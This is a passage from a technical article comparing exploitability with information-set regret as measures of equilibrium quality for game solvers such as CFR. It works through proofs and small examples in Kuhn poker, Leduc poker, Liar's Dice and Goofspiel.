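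The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose a player makes ten choices in a row, each wrong choice reduces the payoff by one unit, and the player's strategy gets all ten wrong. One-step regret is 1 at every choice. The regret defined by Kroer and colleagues is 10 at the first choice and falls to 1 at the last, so its maximum is ten times as large. This version measures how much the player could still gain by correcting every choice from a given point onward, while one-step regret shows where the individual mistakes are.

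If every information set has positive weight, however, the two maxima are zero for exactly the same profiles. When no single change of action helps, play at the last decisions is optimal. Given that later play, the decisions just before them are optimal too, and the same argument applies back to the start of the game.

### A game with two moves

Kroer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a zero-sum game that has no hidden information. Player 1 can choose $x$, which ends the game and wins one unit from player 2, or $y$, which gives player 2 a move. Player 2 can then choose $x$ and win five units, or $y$ and win nothing. The profile in which player 1 always chooses $x$ and player 2 plans to choose $y$ is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would get 0 instead of 1 by switching and player 2 never gets to move.

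Suppose that player 1 errs and chooses $y$ with probability $e$. Player 1 earns $1-e$ on average and could earn 1, a deviation gain of $e$. Player 2 could win five more units whenever the error occurs, a deviation gain of $5e$. NashConv is therefore $6e$, and exploitability is $3e$. The counterfactual regret at player 2's decision is $5e$, which is also small when $e$ is small. But once player 2 has the move, choosing $y$ forgoes five units, so the information-set regret is 5 for every value of $e$. If player 1 errs once in a thousand games, NashConv is 0.006 and the maximum information-set regret is still 5.

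NashConv does not depend on player 2's strategy in this game. If player 2 corrects the mistake and replies with $x$, player 1's payoff falls to $1-6e$. Player 1's deviation gain rises to $6e$, player 2's falls to zero, and the sum stays the same. Someone comparing two solvers by exploitability alone could not tell which had found the sensible reply. The correction does reduce the maximum information-set regret, from 5 to $6e$, which is the regret remaining at player 1's decision.

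Running CFR on this game shows how far apart the various regrets can be. In the first round, both players choose at random. Player 1 learns that $x$ is better than $y$, player 2 learns the same, and from the second round on both always choose $x$. Player 2's decision now has weight zero, so the regrets stored there never change again. After 100 rounds, each player's average strategy chooses $y$ with probability 0.005. These are the results:

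| Quantity after 100 rounds | Value |
|---|---|
| Average overall regret, player 1 | 0.0175 |
| Average overall regret, player 2 | 0.0125 |
| NashConv of the average profile | 0.03 |
| Counterfactual regret at player 2's decision, average profile | 0.000125 |
| Information-set regret at player 2's decision, average profile | 0.025 |

Here player 2 found the right reply after one round. In a larger game, the right reply may depend on later decisions that the program has not worked out yet, so the stored regrets can preserve an early mistake.

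### The regrets in Kuhn poker

When both players in Kuhn poker act at random, a player who holds the king and faces a bet has the largest regret. Calling wins two units and folding loses one. A player who does each half the time earns 0.5 on average but could earn 2 by always calling, so the regret is 1.5. With the queen, calling is worth 0 on average because the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. Folding still loses one unit, so a random player earns −0.5 on average and has a regret of 0.5.

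The same calculation at all twelve information sets gives the following regrets. The second column shows the weight $W_i^\sigma(I)$, which is the same for all three cards.

| Decision | Weight | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, opening | 1/3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Player 1, facing a bet after passing | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Player 2, facing a bet | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
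| Player 2, after a pass | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The one-step version gives the same figures. Player 2 acts only once in a hand, so has no later decisions to correct. Player 1 has a later decision after passing, but with any card, opening with a bet is at least as good as passing and then playing perfectly.

Multiplying each regret by its weight gives the counterfactual regret, which changes the ranking. Facing a bet while holding the king still ranks first, at 0.25. But the opening decisions, at 0.125 each, now rank above facing a bet while holding the jack or queen, at about 0.083. A random opening loses less each time, but opening decisions come up more often.

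Information-set regret in Kuhn poker cannot exceed 3. For any pair of cards, the player with the higher card can win two units, win one or lose one, so the best and worst outcomes are three units apart. Kroer and colleagues use the same kind of bound as a reference for Leduc 5, an enlarged Leduc poker with ten cards. They give the largest possible regret as 22, but their companion paper gives 23.

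The near-equilibrium profile discussed earlier, in which player 1 occasionally passes with the king and then folds it, reaches this limit of 3. Here is how it compares with random play:

| Profile | NashConv | Maximum information-set regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both players act at random | 0.917 | 1.5 |
| Near-equilibrium, but player 1 folds the king | 0.00083 | 3 |

The near-equilibrium profile is 1,100 times better than random play by NashConv, but twice as bad by maximum regret. Nobody choosing a strategy to play with would prefer the random one. Maximum regret depends only on the worst decision, so it does not change if every other decision improves. It is therefore a poor guide to overall quality unless exploitability is reported alongside it.

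### Information sets that play cannot reach

The formula for $\mu(h)$ fails when $W_i^\sigma(I)=0$, because Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero. The formula can still work at a set that play never reaches. In the equilibrium where player 1 always opens by betting with the king, play never reaches the set "king, passed, facing a bet", but only because of player 1's own choice, and that factor cancels. After a pass, player 2 sometimes bets with the jack but never with the queen, so player 2 must hold the jack. The regret for folding is 3, as before.

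A set that contains a single position also causes no difficulty. In the two-move game, player 2 knows the position after $y$, so the regret is 5 even when $e=0$.

The difficulty arises when chance and the opponents never let play reach a set that has several positions. At the other end of Kuhn's family of equilibria, player 1 never opens with a bet. Suppose player 2 holds the queen, faces a bet anyway, and believes with probability $p$ that player 1 holds the king. Calling is worth $2-4p$ and folding is worth −1. Player 2's equilibrium strategy calls a third of the time and so earns $-\frac43p$. The regret depends entirely on the belief:

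| Probability of the king | Best action | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | call | 2 |
| 1/2 | call | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | either | 0 |
| 1 | fold | 1/3 |

One remedy is to give every action at least a tiny probability, so that every set has positive weight. Ren and colleagues set this minimum to $10^{-15}$ when they measured solvers that do not otherwise use perturbations. The minimum barely changes exploitability, but it can determine the regret. If player 1 bets the jack and the king only because of the minimum, both bets are equally likely and $p$ is 1/2. The regret is then about 2/3, however small the minimum is. Yet this profile is a sequential equilibrium, and its regret would be zero with a belief of 3/4. A large regret measured this way may therefore come from the choice of minimum probabilities rather than from poor play.

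Equal forced probabilities also favour explanations of a surprise that involve fewer mistakes. A position that requires two forced actions has a weight of around $10^{-30}$, against $10^{-15}$ for a position that requires one, so the player will almost rule out the position with two mistakes, even if those mistakes are far more natural.

Larger forced probabilities raise the regret. A player who must fold the king with probability $\xi$ when facing a bet has a regret of $3\xi$ there, even in an exact equilibrium of the perturbed game. At $\xi=0.1$ the regret is 0.3 units. Ren and colleagues treat a maximum regret of zero as the sign of an exact equilibrium in the perturbed game, but if regret is measured against unrestricted play, its maximum can reach zero only in the limit as the forced probabilities vanish.

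The other remedy is to state the beliefs along with the strategies, as *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) does. When these beliefs replace $\mu(h)$, every regret has a definite value. But the result measures the strategies and the beliefs together, so bad strategies can have low regret if the beliefs are chosen to favor them. In the example, player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding at $p=3/4$, so any mixture of the two has zero regret under that belief.

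Beliefs therefore need their own restrictions, such as the limit condition of Kreps and Wilson. A forced probability is a simple way to obtain such beliefs automatically. It is worth repeating the measurement with forced probabilities that differ between actions, to see whether a large regret persists.

### Approximate equilibria in economics

Economists compared these two ways of measuring a small gain long before anyone applied them to solvers. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), Roy Radner studied firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. He assumed that firms are satisfied with getting close to their best responses. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time.

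Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, observed that this result depends on when one measures the gain. Radner required each player to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff after every history, but valued payoffs as of the start of the game, so with discounting, a large gain in the distant future counts for very little. Mailath and colleagues instead measured the gain at the moment the player would deviate, and called a profile that passes this test a contemporaneous perfect $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

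They explained the difference with a repeated prisoners' dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 0 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Suppose both cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on. If the players are patient enough, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 1. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a last round 100 periods away, this gain is worth $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$ at the start, so cooperation passes Radner's test with a tolerance of 0.01. But when the last round arrives, the gain is worth 1, so for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, the only contemporaneous perfect $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is to defect in every round.

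Radner's gain is the contemporaneous gain multiplied by the discount factor for the time until the decision, just as counterfactual regret in poker is information-set regret multiplied by the weight of the set, $W_i^\sigma(I)$. Radner also considered valuing payoffs from the time of the decision. According to Mailath and colleagues, he then averaged them over all the remaining rounds, so a gain of one unit was again small unless the end was near.

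Their work also suggests what a small maximum regret might mean. An economist never knows the exact payoffs in a real situation, so wants to find every profile that could be an equilibrium under slightly different payoffs. Mailath and colleagues proved that if a profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium after the payoffs change by at most $\varepsilon/2$, it is a contemporaneous perfect $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original game. The converse holds for deterministic strategies. Radner's test lacks this property because it can accept a profile that is far from rational in every similar game.

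The restriction to deterministic strategies matters for solvers because they often leave small probabilities on bad actions. Suppose one action always yields one unit less than another, and a player takes the worse action with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected loss is only $\varepsilon$, but no slight change in the payoffs would make that action worth taking. A low maximum regret therefore does not show that a solver's output would be an exact equilibrium of a similar game.

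Mailath and colleagues assumed that players observe all earlier actions. For games with hidden information, Myerson and Reny's *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* (2020) defines a conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, which they use to characterize sequential equilibrium. In a conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, given any information that the player can receive with positive probability. If every action and chance move in a finite game has positive probability, this is the same as a maximum information-set regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

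Without that condition, the bad equilibrium of the two-move game satisfies the definition even with $\varepsilon=0$, because player 2 never gets to move. The full characterization excludes this equilibrium because, in any nearby profile that gives every action positive probability, player 2 sometimes gets to move, and replying with $y$ lowers player 2's payoff by almost five units.

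## Evidence from proof: how the two measures bound each other

If a profile has low regret at every information set, its exploitability is also low. However, a profile can have low exploitability and still have very large regret at some information set. Both facts have short proofs that assume perfect recall but don't depend on which solver produced the profile.

### From the first decisions to the whole game

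Let $F_i$ be the collection of player $i$'s first information sets, those that the player reaches without having acted before. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three of them, one for each card. All six of player 2's information sets belong to $F_2$, because player 2 acts only once. The deviation gain is a weighted sum of the regrets at these sets:

$$\delta_i(\sigma)=\sum_{I\in F_i}W_i^\sigma(I)\,r_i(I).$$

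To see why, sort the possible plays by where player $i$ first acts. If player $i$ never acts in a play, its probability and payoff do not depend on player $i$'s strategy, so these plays contribute a constant $k$. Every other play passes through exactly one set in $F_i$. Since player $i$ has not acted on the way there, $W_i^\sigma(I)$ is simply the probability that play reaches that set. The payoff of any strategy $\sigma_i'$ is therefore

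$$u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})=k+\sum_{I\in F_i}W_i^\sigma(I)\sum_{h\in I}\mu(h)\,u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid h).$$

Under perfect recall, no later information set can follow two different first sets, because the player would have to forget which one they came from. The player can therefore maximize each term of the sum separately. Doing so raises the inner sum at $I$ by exactly $r_i(I)$, by the definition of information-set regret, and a set with weight zero contributes nothing. This proves the formula.

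A play can reach only one set in $F_i$, so the weights add up to at most 1, and the weighted sum cannot exceed the largest regret in it:

$$\delta_i(\sigma)\le\max_{I\in F_i}r_i(I)\le r^{\max}(\sigma),$$

where $r^{\max}(\sigma)$ is the maximum information-set regret. Adding this up over $n$ players gives a NashConv of at most $n\,r^{\max}$, so exploitability is at most $r^{\max}$. The size of the game does not enter.

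For the random profile in Kuhn poker, the formula gives the same deviation gains as the earlier calculation from best-response values. Player 1's three opening decisions each have weight 1/3 and regret 0.375, so Player 1's gain is 0.375. Player 2's six decisions each have weight 1/6, and their regrets add up to 3.25, so Player 2's gain is 13/24.

### When only one action changes

One-step regret needs a larger factor, because it corrects only one mistake at a time. Let $D_i$ be the most decisions that player $i$ can face in a single play. Then

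$$\delta_i(\sigma)\le D_i\,\max_I r_i^{\text{one}}(I).$$

The proof moves the player from their current strategy to a best response one decision at a time. Let $\tau^k$ be the strategy that follows the best response for the player's first $k$ decisions in a play and the current strategy after that, so $\tau^0$ is the current strategy. Going from $\tau^{k-1}$ to $\tau^k$ changes only the player's $k$-th decision. If play reaches that decision, the change gains at most the one-step regret there. A play contains at most one $k$-th decision, so the change raises the expected payoff by at most the largest one-step regret. After $D_i$ such changes, the player is using $\tau^{D_i}$, which is the best response.

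The same argument can start at any information set, so maximum information-set regret is at most $D$ times maximum one-step regret, where $D$ is the larger of the players' $D_i$. No smaller factor works in general. In the earlier example of ten wrong choices in a row, one-step regret is 1 everywhere and the deviation gain is 10.

Ren and colleagues use one-step regret and compare NashConv, which they call exploitability, with the maximum regret multiplied by the total number of information sets. They say that NashConv is typically far below this product. The argument above gives a guarantee with a much smaller factor, $D_1+D_2$:

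| Game | Information sets | $D_1+D_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 3 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 288 | 8 |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 780 | 8 |
| Liar's Dice, 6 faces | 24,576 | 13 |

Adding cards creates more information sets but does not lengthen a play. In Leduc poker, each of the two betting rounds has at most four actions: a check, a bet, a raise and a call. In Liar's Dice, the players take turns making higher claims about two hidden dice until one challenges the other. There are twelve possible claims, so a play has at most thirteen decisions, including the challenge. The loser pays the winner one unit. If the maximum one-step regret is 0.01, the upper bound on NashConv in Liar's Dice is 246 units when calculated from the number of information sets, and 0.13 when calculated from the maximum number of decisions in a play.

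Zinkevich and colleagues proved a result for CFR that, for a single profile, bounds a player's deviation gain by the sum of the counterfactual regrets at all of that player's information sets. Each counterfactual regret is a one-step regret multiplied by its weight. Replacing every weight with 1 and every one-step regret with the largest one gives a bound equal to the number of information sets times the largest one-step regret. This bound can be much looser. For player 1 in random Kuhn poker, the gain is 0.375 and the sum of counterfactual regrets is 0.792. Multiplying the largest one-step regret by two decisions gives 3, and multiplying it by six information sets gives 9.

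Even the weights are guaranteed to be probabilities only under perfect recall. In *Regret Minimization in Games and the Development of Champion Multiplayer Computer Poker-Playing Agents*, Gibson (2014) describes a player who chooses between two actions and then forgets which one they took. The next information set contains both resulting positions. Each has weight 1 because the weight leaves out the probability of the player's own choice, so the set's weight is 2, which is too large to be a probability.

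### How much regret a small deviation gain allows

In the other direction, the limit depends on how often play reaches the information set:

$$r_i(I)\le\frac{\delta_i(\sigma)}{\pi^\sigma(I)}\qquad\text{if }\pi^\sigma(I)>0.$$

Suppose player $i$ switches to a best response at $I$ and at their later decisions but keeps the current strategy everywhere else. Only plays that reach $I$ are affected, and they gain $r_i(I)$ on average, so the player's expected payoff rises by $\pi^\sigma(I)\,r_i(I)$. The best deviation gains $\delta_i(\sigma)$, so this one cannot gain more. Dividing by the reach probability $\pi^\sigma(I)$ gives $r_i(I) \le \delta_i(\sigma)/\pi^\sigma(I)$.

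A deviation gain of 0.001 therefore allows a regret of up to 0.01 at a set that play reaches once in ten games, but up to 10 at a set reached once in 10,000. To guarantee a regret below 0.01 at the rarer set, a solver would have to reduce the deviation gain to one millionth. The two-move game shows that this limit cannot be improved, since player 2's gain of $5e$ divided by the reach probability $e$ equals the regret of 5.

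If play never reaches an information set, the deviation gain does not limit the regret there. In Guess-the-Ace, guessing "ace of spades" has a regret of about 962 dollars, although exploitability is zero. Raising the prize to a million dollars would make the regret a thousand times larger without changing exploitability.

The reach probability in this limit includes the player's own choices, which counterfactual weight leaves out. In the Kuhn equilibrium where player 1 always bets the king, the set "king, passed, facing a bet" has counterfactual weight 1/18. If player 1 would fold there, the regret is 3 and the counterfactual regret is 1/6, although neither player can gain by deviating. Even an exact Nash equilibrium can have substantial counterfactual regret at a set the player chooses to avoid.

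Forcing every action to have a minimum probability gives every information set a positive reach probability, but the resulting bound on regret may be too weak to use. The last decision in the longest play of Leduc poker comes after seven actions. If each has a probability of 0.01, their product is $10^{-14}$, before including the probability of the cards. A solver would need a deviation gain below $10^{-16}$ to guarantee a regret under 0.01 there. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, so rounding errors could be larger than the required gain.

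Maximum information-set regret is therefore the stricter test. If it is below 0.01, exploitability is also below 0.01 in any game, but the maximum regret can exceed any fixed multiple of exploitability.

### The CFR algorithm and its guarantee

CFR has a guarantee for exploitability but none for maximum regret. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions. For each action $a$ at each information set $I$, it stores a regret total $R(I,a)$ and a strategy total $S(I,a)$, both initially zero. Each iteration has four steps:

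1. Compute the counterfactual value of each action, $v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_c(h)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\,u_i(\sigma_{I\to a}\mid h)$, and the average of these values under the current strategy, $v_i(I)=\sum_a\sigma_i(I,a)\,v_i(I,a)$.
2. Add $v_i(I,a)-v_i(I)$ to $R(I,a)$.
3. Add $\pi_i^\sigma(I)\,\sigma_i(I,a)$ to $S(I,a)$.
4. Give each action a new probability in proportion to $R(I,a)$ if that total is positive, and zero otherwise. If no total at $I$ is positive, return to equal probabilities.

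At the end, the program divides each strategy total by the sum of the totals at its information set. This gives the average profile $\bar\sigma$. The guarantee applies to this average, not to the strategies of the last iteration.

In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 passes and then faces a bet while holding the king. On the first iteration, calling has a counterfactual value of 1/3 and folding has a value of −1/6. Subtracting their average, 1/12, gives regret totals of +1/4 for calling and −1/4 for folding, so player 1 always calls with the king on the second iteration. By the same calculation, player 1 always calls with the queen and always folds the jack.

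Zinkevich and colleagues proved that after $T$ iterations, player $i$'s average overall regret satisfies

$$R_i^T\le\frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of the player's information sets, and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them.

The proof begins at a single information set. Let $Q$ be the sum of the squares of the positive regret totals there. Because step 4 makes the probabilities proportional to those totals,

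$$\sum_a\max(R(I,a),0)\,\big(v_i(I,a)-v_i(I)\big)=0.$$

Expanding the squares after an update gives cross terms, which sum to zero by this equation. That leaves only the squares of the new regrets, each at most $\Delta_i^2$, so each iteration raises $Q$ by at most $|A_i|\Delta_i^2$. After $T$ iterations, no regret total exceeds $\Delta_i\sqrt{|A_i|\,T}$, so the average regret is at most $\Delta_i\sqrt{|A_i|}/\sqrt T$.

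The proof combines the information sets by switching the player to the best single strategy in hindsight one decision at a time, as in the proof for one-step regret. This shows that average overall regret is at most the sum of the positive average counterfactual regrets, so multiplying the bound for one set by the number of sets completes the proof. Zinkevich and colleagues reach the same sum by working backwards from the last decisions.

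In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' average regrets add up to the NashConv of the average profile, so exploitability also falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations.

The constant in the theorem is generous, and later versions reduce it. Gibson quotes one that groups a player's information sets by the player's own earlier actions and adds up the square roots of the group sizes. Zinkevich and colleagues give another for poker. Since the probabilities of the possible cards add up to 1, the number of cards drops out and only the number of betting sequences matters. In Kuhn poker, these versions guarantee a NashConv of 0.01 after the following numbers of iterations:

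| Version of the bound | Iterations |
|---|---|
| All information sets | 46.1 million |
| Grouped by the player's own actions | 11.2 million |
| Betting sequences only | 5.1 million |

In practice, exploitability usually falls faster than $1/\sqrt T$. Zinkevich and colleagues ran a version of CFR that samples one deal per iteration on a simplified form of Texas hold'em. Between 200 million and 2 billion iterations, exploitability within the simplified game fell from just under 13 to 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. That is almost a sixfold reduction, whereas a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ would give a little over threefold.

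### Why the guarantee fails at rarely reached sets

Write the guarantee as a NashConv of at most $K/\sqrt T$, where $K$ depends only on the game. The limit from the previous proof then gives a regret of at most

$$r_i(I)\le\frac{K}{\pi^{\bar\sigma}(I)\sqrt T}$$

at each information set. If the reach probability of $I$ settles at some positive level, the regret there goes to zero. This can still take a very long time, because the number of iterations needed for a given regret grows with the square of $1/\pi^{\bar\sigma}(I)$. A set that play reaches once in 10,000 games needs 100 million times as many iterations as a set that play always reaches.

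But the reach probability may fall as the program runs. In the two-move game, player 2 gets to move with probability $1/(2T)$ under the average profile, so the upper bound on player 2's regret becomes $2K\sqrt T$, which rises with every iteration. The theorem does not guarantee that CFR finds the right reply there, although it does in this game.

An example by Brown and Sandholm shows how long an early error can last. A player chooses among three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On the first iteration, the player chooses each with probability 1/3 and loses about 333,333 units on average. The first two actions both do far better than this average, so their regrets are 333,333 and 333,334. After that, each iteration changes the regrets by only about half a unit, so CFR takes 471,407 iterations to settle permanently on the better action.

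That calculation assumes that play always reaches the decision. If the opponent begins to avoid it after the first iteration, and the decision's weight falls to one thousandth, each later update is a thousand times smaller. CFR would then need roughly 471 million iterations to correct the same error. Brown and Sandholm give later iterations more weight, in proportion to the iteration number, which lets CFR correct the error in the original example in only 970 iterations. This reduces the influence of early errors, but it does not put a lower limit on the reach probability.

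*Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* proves that a modified CFR+ has the same guarantee in a perturbed game, where players must give every action a minimum probability, as CFR has in the original game. These minimums keep the reach probability of every information set above some fixed level, so the regret at every set must eventually vanish, provided that players may deviate only to strategies that respect the minimums.

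### Zero regret is weaker than perfection

Exploitability is never larger than maximum regret, so a profile with zero maximum regret is a Nash equilibrium. The two-move game shows that a Nash equilibrium can still have positive maximum regret. An EFPE always has zero maximum regret if the beliefs at unreached information sets come from the perturbed games that define it.

To prove this, take an equilibrium of a perturbed game in which every action has probability at least $\xi$. Let $|A|$ be the largest number of actions at any information set and $\Delta$ the range of payoffs. At any information set, a player could follow an unrestricted best response with probability $1-|A|\xi$ and otherwise choose uniformly at random, which still gives every action probability at least $\xi$. Over at most $D$ decisions, this strategy departs from the best response with probability at most $D|A|\xi$, so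 it loses at most $D|A|\xi\Delta$. The equilibrium strategy does at least as well, so its regret is also at most $D|A|\xi\Delta$, which goes to zero as $\xi$ does.

A one-shot zero-sum game shows that the converse fails. The row player chooses Up or Down while the column player chooses Left or Right, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 1 |
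| **Down** | 0 | 0 |

If the row player plays Down and the column player plays Left, both get 0, and neither can change their own payoff by switching actions. Each player has one information set, which play always reaches, and the regret at both sets is zero.

Down is weakly dominated, since Up is just as good against Left and better against Right. In a perturbed game, the column player chooses Right with probability at least $\xi$, so Up earns at least $\xi$ more than Down. The row player therefore chooses Down only as often as the rules require. The column player prefers Left because the row player sometimes chooses Up. As $\xi$ goes to zero, these equilibria converge to Up and Left, which is the only EFPE.

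However, the profile of Down and Left is a sequential equilibrium. A profile is a sequential equilibrium if it is the limit of profiles that give every action positive probability and whose maximum regret goes to zero. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) credits this theorem to Kreps and Wilson, and it closely resembles Myerson and Reny's characterization. If each player chooses the other action with probability $\xi$, the row player's regret is $\xi(1-\xi)$ and the column player's is $\xi^2$, and both go to zero as $\xi$ does.

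Zero maximum regret corresponds to sequential equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium but weaker than extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE). Farina (2024) notes in *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* that neither avoiding dominated strategies nor being sequentially rational implies the other. Quasi-perfect equilibrium meets both requirements, but zero regret does not guarantee that a profile avoids dominated strategies.

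The difference between sequential equilibrium and EFPE depends on ties. If Up paid slightly more than Down against Left, Down would have positive regret. Pimienta and Shen show that the two concepts coincide in generic games, so such ties are exceptional when payoffs are arbitrary numbers. They are common in poker because many different plays end with the same amount in the pot.

### Does vanishing regret give a perturbed equilibrium?

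Ren and colleagues claim that, for a fixed forced probability $\xi$, a profile becomes an exact equilibrium of the perturbed game as its maximum regret goes to zero. Whether this is right depends on which deviations are considered.

Their definition allows unrestricted deviations, which leave some regret even in an exact equilibrium of the perturbed game. The small game above has one equilibrium for each $\xi$ below one half, in which the players choose Up and Left with probability $1-\xi$. Here is how it compares with a profile in which the row player chooses Down as often as possible:

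| Regret | Up and Left | Down and Left |
|---|---|---|
| Row player, all deviations | $\xi^2$ | $\xi(1-\xi)$ |
| Column player, all deviations | $\xi(1-\xi)$ | $\xi^2$ |
| Maximum, all deviations | $\xi(1-\xi)$ | $\xi(1-\xi)$ |
| Maximum, permitted deviations only | 0 | $\xi(1-2\xi)$ |

With all deviations allowed, the exact equilibrium and the wrong profile have the same maximum regret and the same NashConv, $\xi$.

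The claim holds if players may deviate only to permitted strategies. The exact equilibrium then has a maximum regret of zero, and the wrong profile has a nonzero maximum regret. In general, the bound on deviation gain also applies inside the perturbed game, so a profile with zero regret against permitted deviations is an equilibrium of that game.

The settings that Ren and colleagues report suggest that their program used permitted deviations, despite the definition. In the smaller Leduc game, they started with a forced probability of 0.01 and reduced it once the maximum regret fell below 0.02. A Leduc player can hold a pair that cannot lose and face the final raise in the largest possible pot. At the usual stakes, calling then wins 13 units and folding loses 9, so a player forced to fold with probability 0.01 has an unrestricted regret of at least 0.22. By that measure, the program could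 never have met its threshold, yet the forced probability fell to 0.001 or less. Unless the program rescaled the payoffs, it must have measured regret in some other way.

Another difficulty is that a profile can meet every threshold as the forced probability shrinks and still not converge to an EFPE. Each time the regret meets the threshold, the algorithm multiplies both the threshold and the forced probability by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant, at between 2 and 10 in the published settings. In the small game, the profile that favours Down has a regret below $\xi$ under either definition, so it would meet every threshold in the sequence. Its limit is Down and Left, a sequential equilibrium but not an EFPE.

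The algorithm would not necessarily produce that profile. Ren and colleagues also prove that its strategies converge to an equilibrium of the perturbed game when the forced probability stays fixed and each stage runs for an unlimited number of iterations, but this theorem does not cover a program that stops each stage at the threshold. To guarantee an EFPE, the threshold would have to shrink faster than the forced probability, and how much faster depends on the game. An action may be wrong only because the opponent could make two or more mistakes, and the regret that reveals the error is then of order $\xi^2$ or smaller.

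### A small payoff gap and a small distance

All these bounds concern payoffs, so a profile that leaves players little to gain might still give actions very different probabilities from those in any equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses between winning 1 unit and winning 0.999 units from player 2, who has no choices. Always choosing 0.999 gives a NashConv of only 0.001, but in the only equilibrium player 1 always chooses 1.

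Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis show in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (2010) that finding a profile close to an actual equilibrium in games with three or more players is, as far as anyone knows, much harder than finding a profile where no player can gain much by deviating.

Two-player zero-sum games are better behaved. Andrew Gilpin, Javier Peña and Tuomas Sandholm (2012), in *First-order algorithm with O(ln(1/ε)) convergence for ε-equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games*, use an error bound that limits the distance to the nearest equilibrium by the payoff gap. Ren and colleagues rely on a bound of the same form:

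$$\text{distance to the nearest equilibrium}\le\frac{\text{NashConv}(\sigma)}{C},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that depends only on the game. Such a constant exists because NashConv in a zero-sum game is the largest of finitely many linear functions, once each strategy is written in terms of the probabilities of the player's own sequences of actions. Its graph consists of flat pieces, so it cannot level off gradually as it approaches zero. It rises from the set of equilibria at no less than some minimum slope, and $C$ is that slope.

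The slope $C$ can be very small. In the example with the two prizes, the distance between the strategies is $\sqrt2$, so $C$ is about 0.0007. Unless $C$ is known, we can't calculate a figure for the distance from a reported exploitability. Still, driving exploitability to zero brings the profile arbitrarily close to some equilibrium.

That equilibrium may be a poor one. In the earlier Kuhn profile, player 1 occasionally passes with the king and then folds it. This profile still has a maximum regret of 3, even though each of its probabilities is within 0.001 of the corresponding probability in an exact Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 always bets the king and would fold it after passing.

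Perturbing the game removes such equilibria, but it can also make $C$ smaller. In the perturbed Up and Down game, the wrong profile has a NashConv of $\xi(1-2\xi)$ against permitted deviations and lies $\sqrt2\,(1-2\xi)$ from the only equilibrium, so $C$ is at most $\xi/\sqrt2$. With a forced probability of $\xi = 0.001$, a solver could report a NashConv below 0.001 for a profile in which the row player chooses the wrong action 99.9 per cent of the time.

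## Evidence from small benchmark games: solvers compared on both measures

The proofs do not establish whether ordinary solvers produce profiles with low exploitability but very large regret at some information set. Researchers easily found such profiles in games small enough to calculate both measures exactly. In Leduc poker with ten cards, two of the fastest solvers for Nash equilibrium had a maximum regret about a hundred times that of modified versions, although all reduced exploitability at nearly the same speed.

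### The test games

Ren and colleagues tested seven versions of four games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, whose rules are described earlier. A third game, Leduc poker, uses a deck with two cards of each rank. Each player antes one chip, receives a private card, and bets. A shared card then appears, and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise, the higher card wins.

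Goofspiel is a bidding game. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to $n$, and a third set of the same cards, shuffled, supplies the prizes. In each round, a prize card is turned face up, both players bid a card at the same time, and the higher bid wins the prize. The players then discard the cards they bid. Each player's payoff is the total value of the prizes they won minus the total value of those their opponent won.

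| Game | Information sets | Of these, forced moves | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 288 | 0 | 1,116 |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 780 | 0 | 5,500 |
| Goofspiel, 3 cards | 546 | 432 | 216 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 34,952 | 27,648 | 13,824 |
| Liar's Dice, 5 faces | 5,120 | 2,560 | 25,575 |
| Liar's Dice, 6 faces | 24,576 | 12,288 | 147,420 |

Ren and colleagues list the information sets and leaves, and the number of forced moves follows from the rules. In Goofspiel, a player with one card left must bid it. In Liar's Dice, a player who faces the highest possible claim can only challenge it. Because claims can only rise, each set of claims can occur in only one order, so the twelve possible claims give $2^{12}=4{,}096$ histories for each of the six rolls. Half of these histories include the highest claim. Regret at a forced move is always zero, so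 forced moves lower the average regret but do not affect exploitability or the maximum regret.

Most decision points in these games also come late. In Leduc poker with five ranks, 750 of the 780 information sets are in the second betting round, and play reaches many of them only after several earlier actions.

### The solvers

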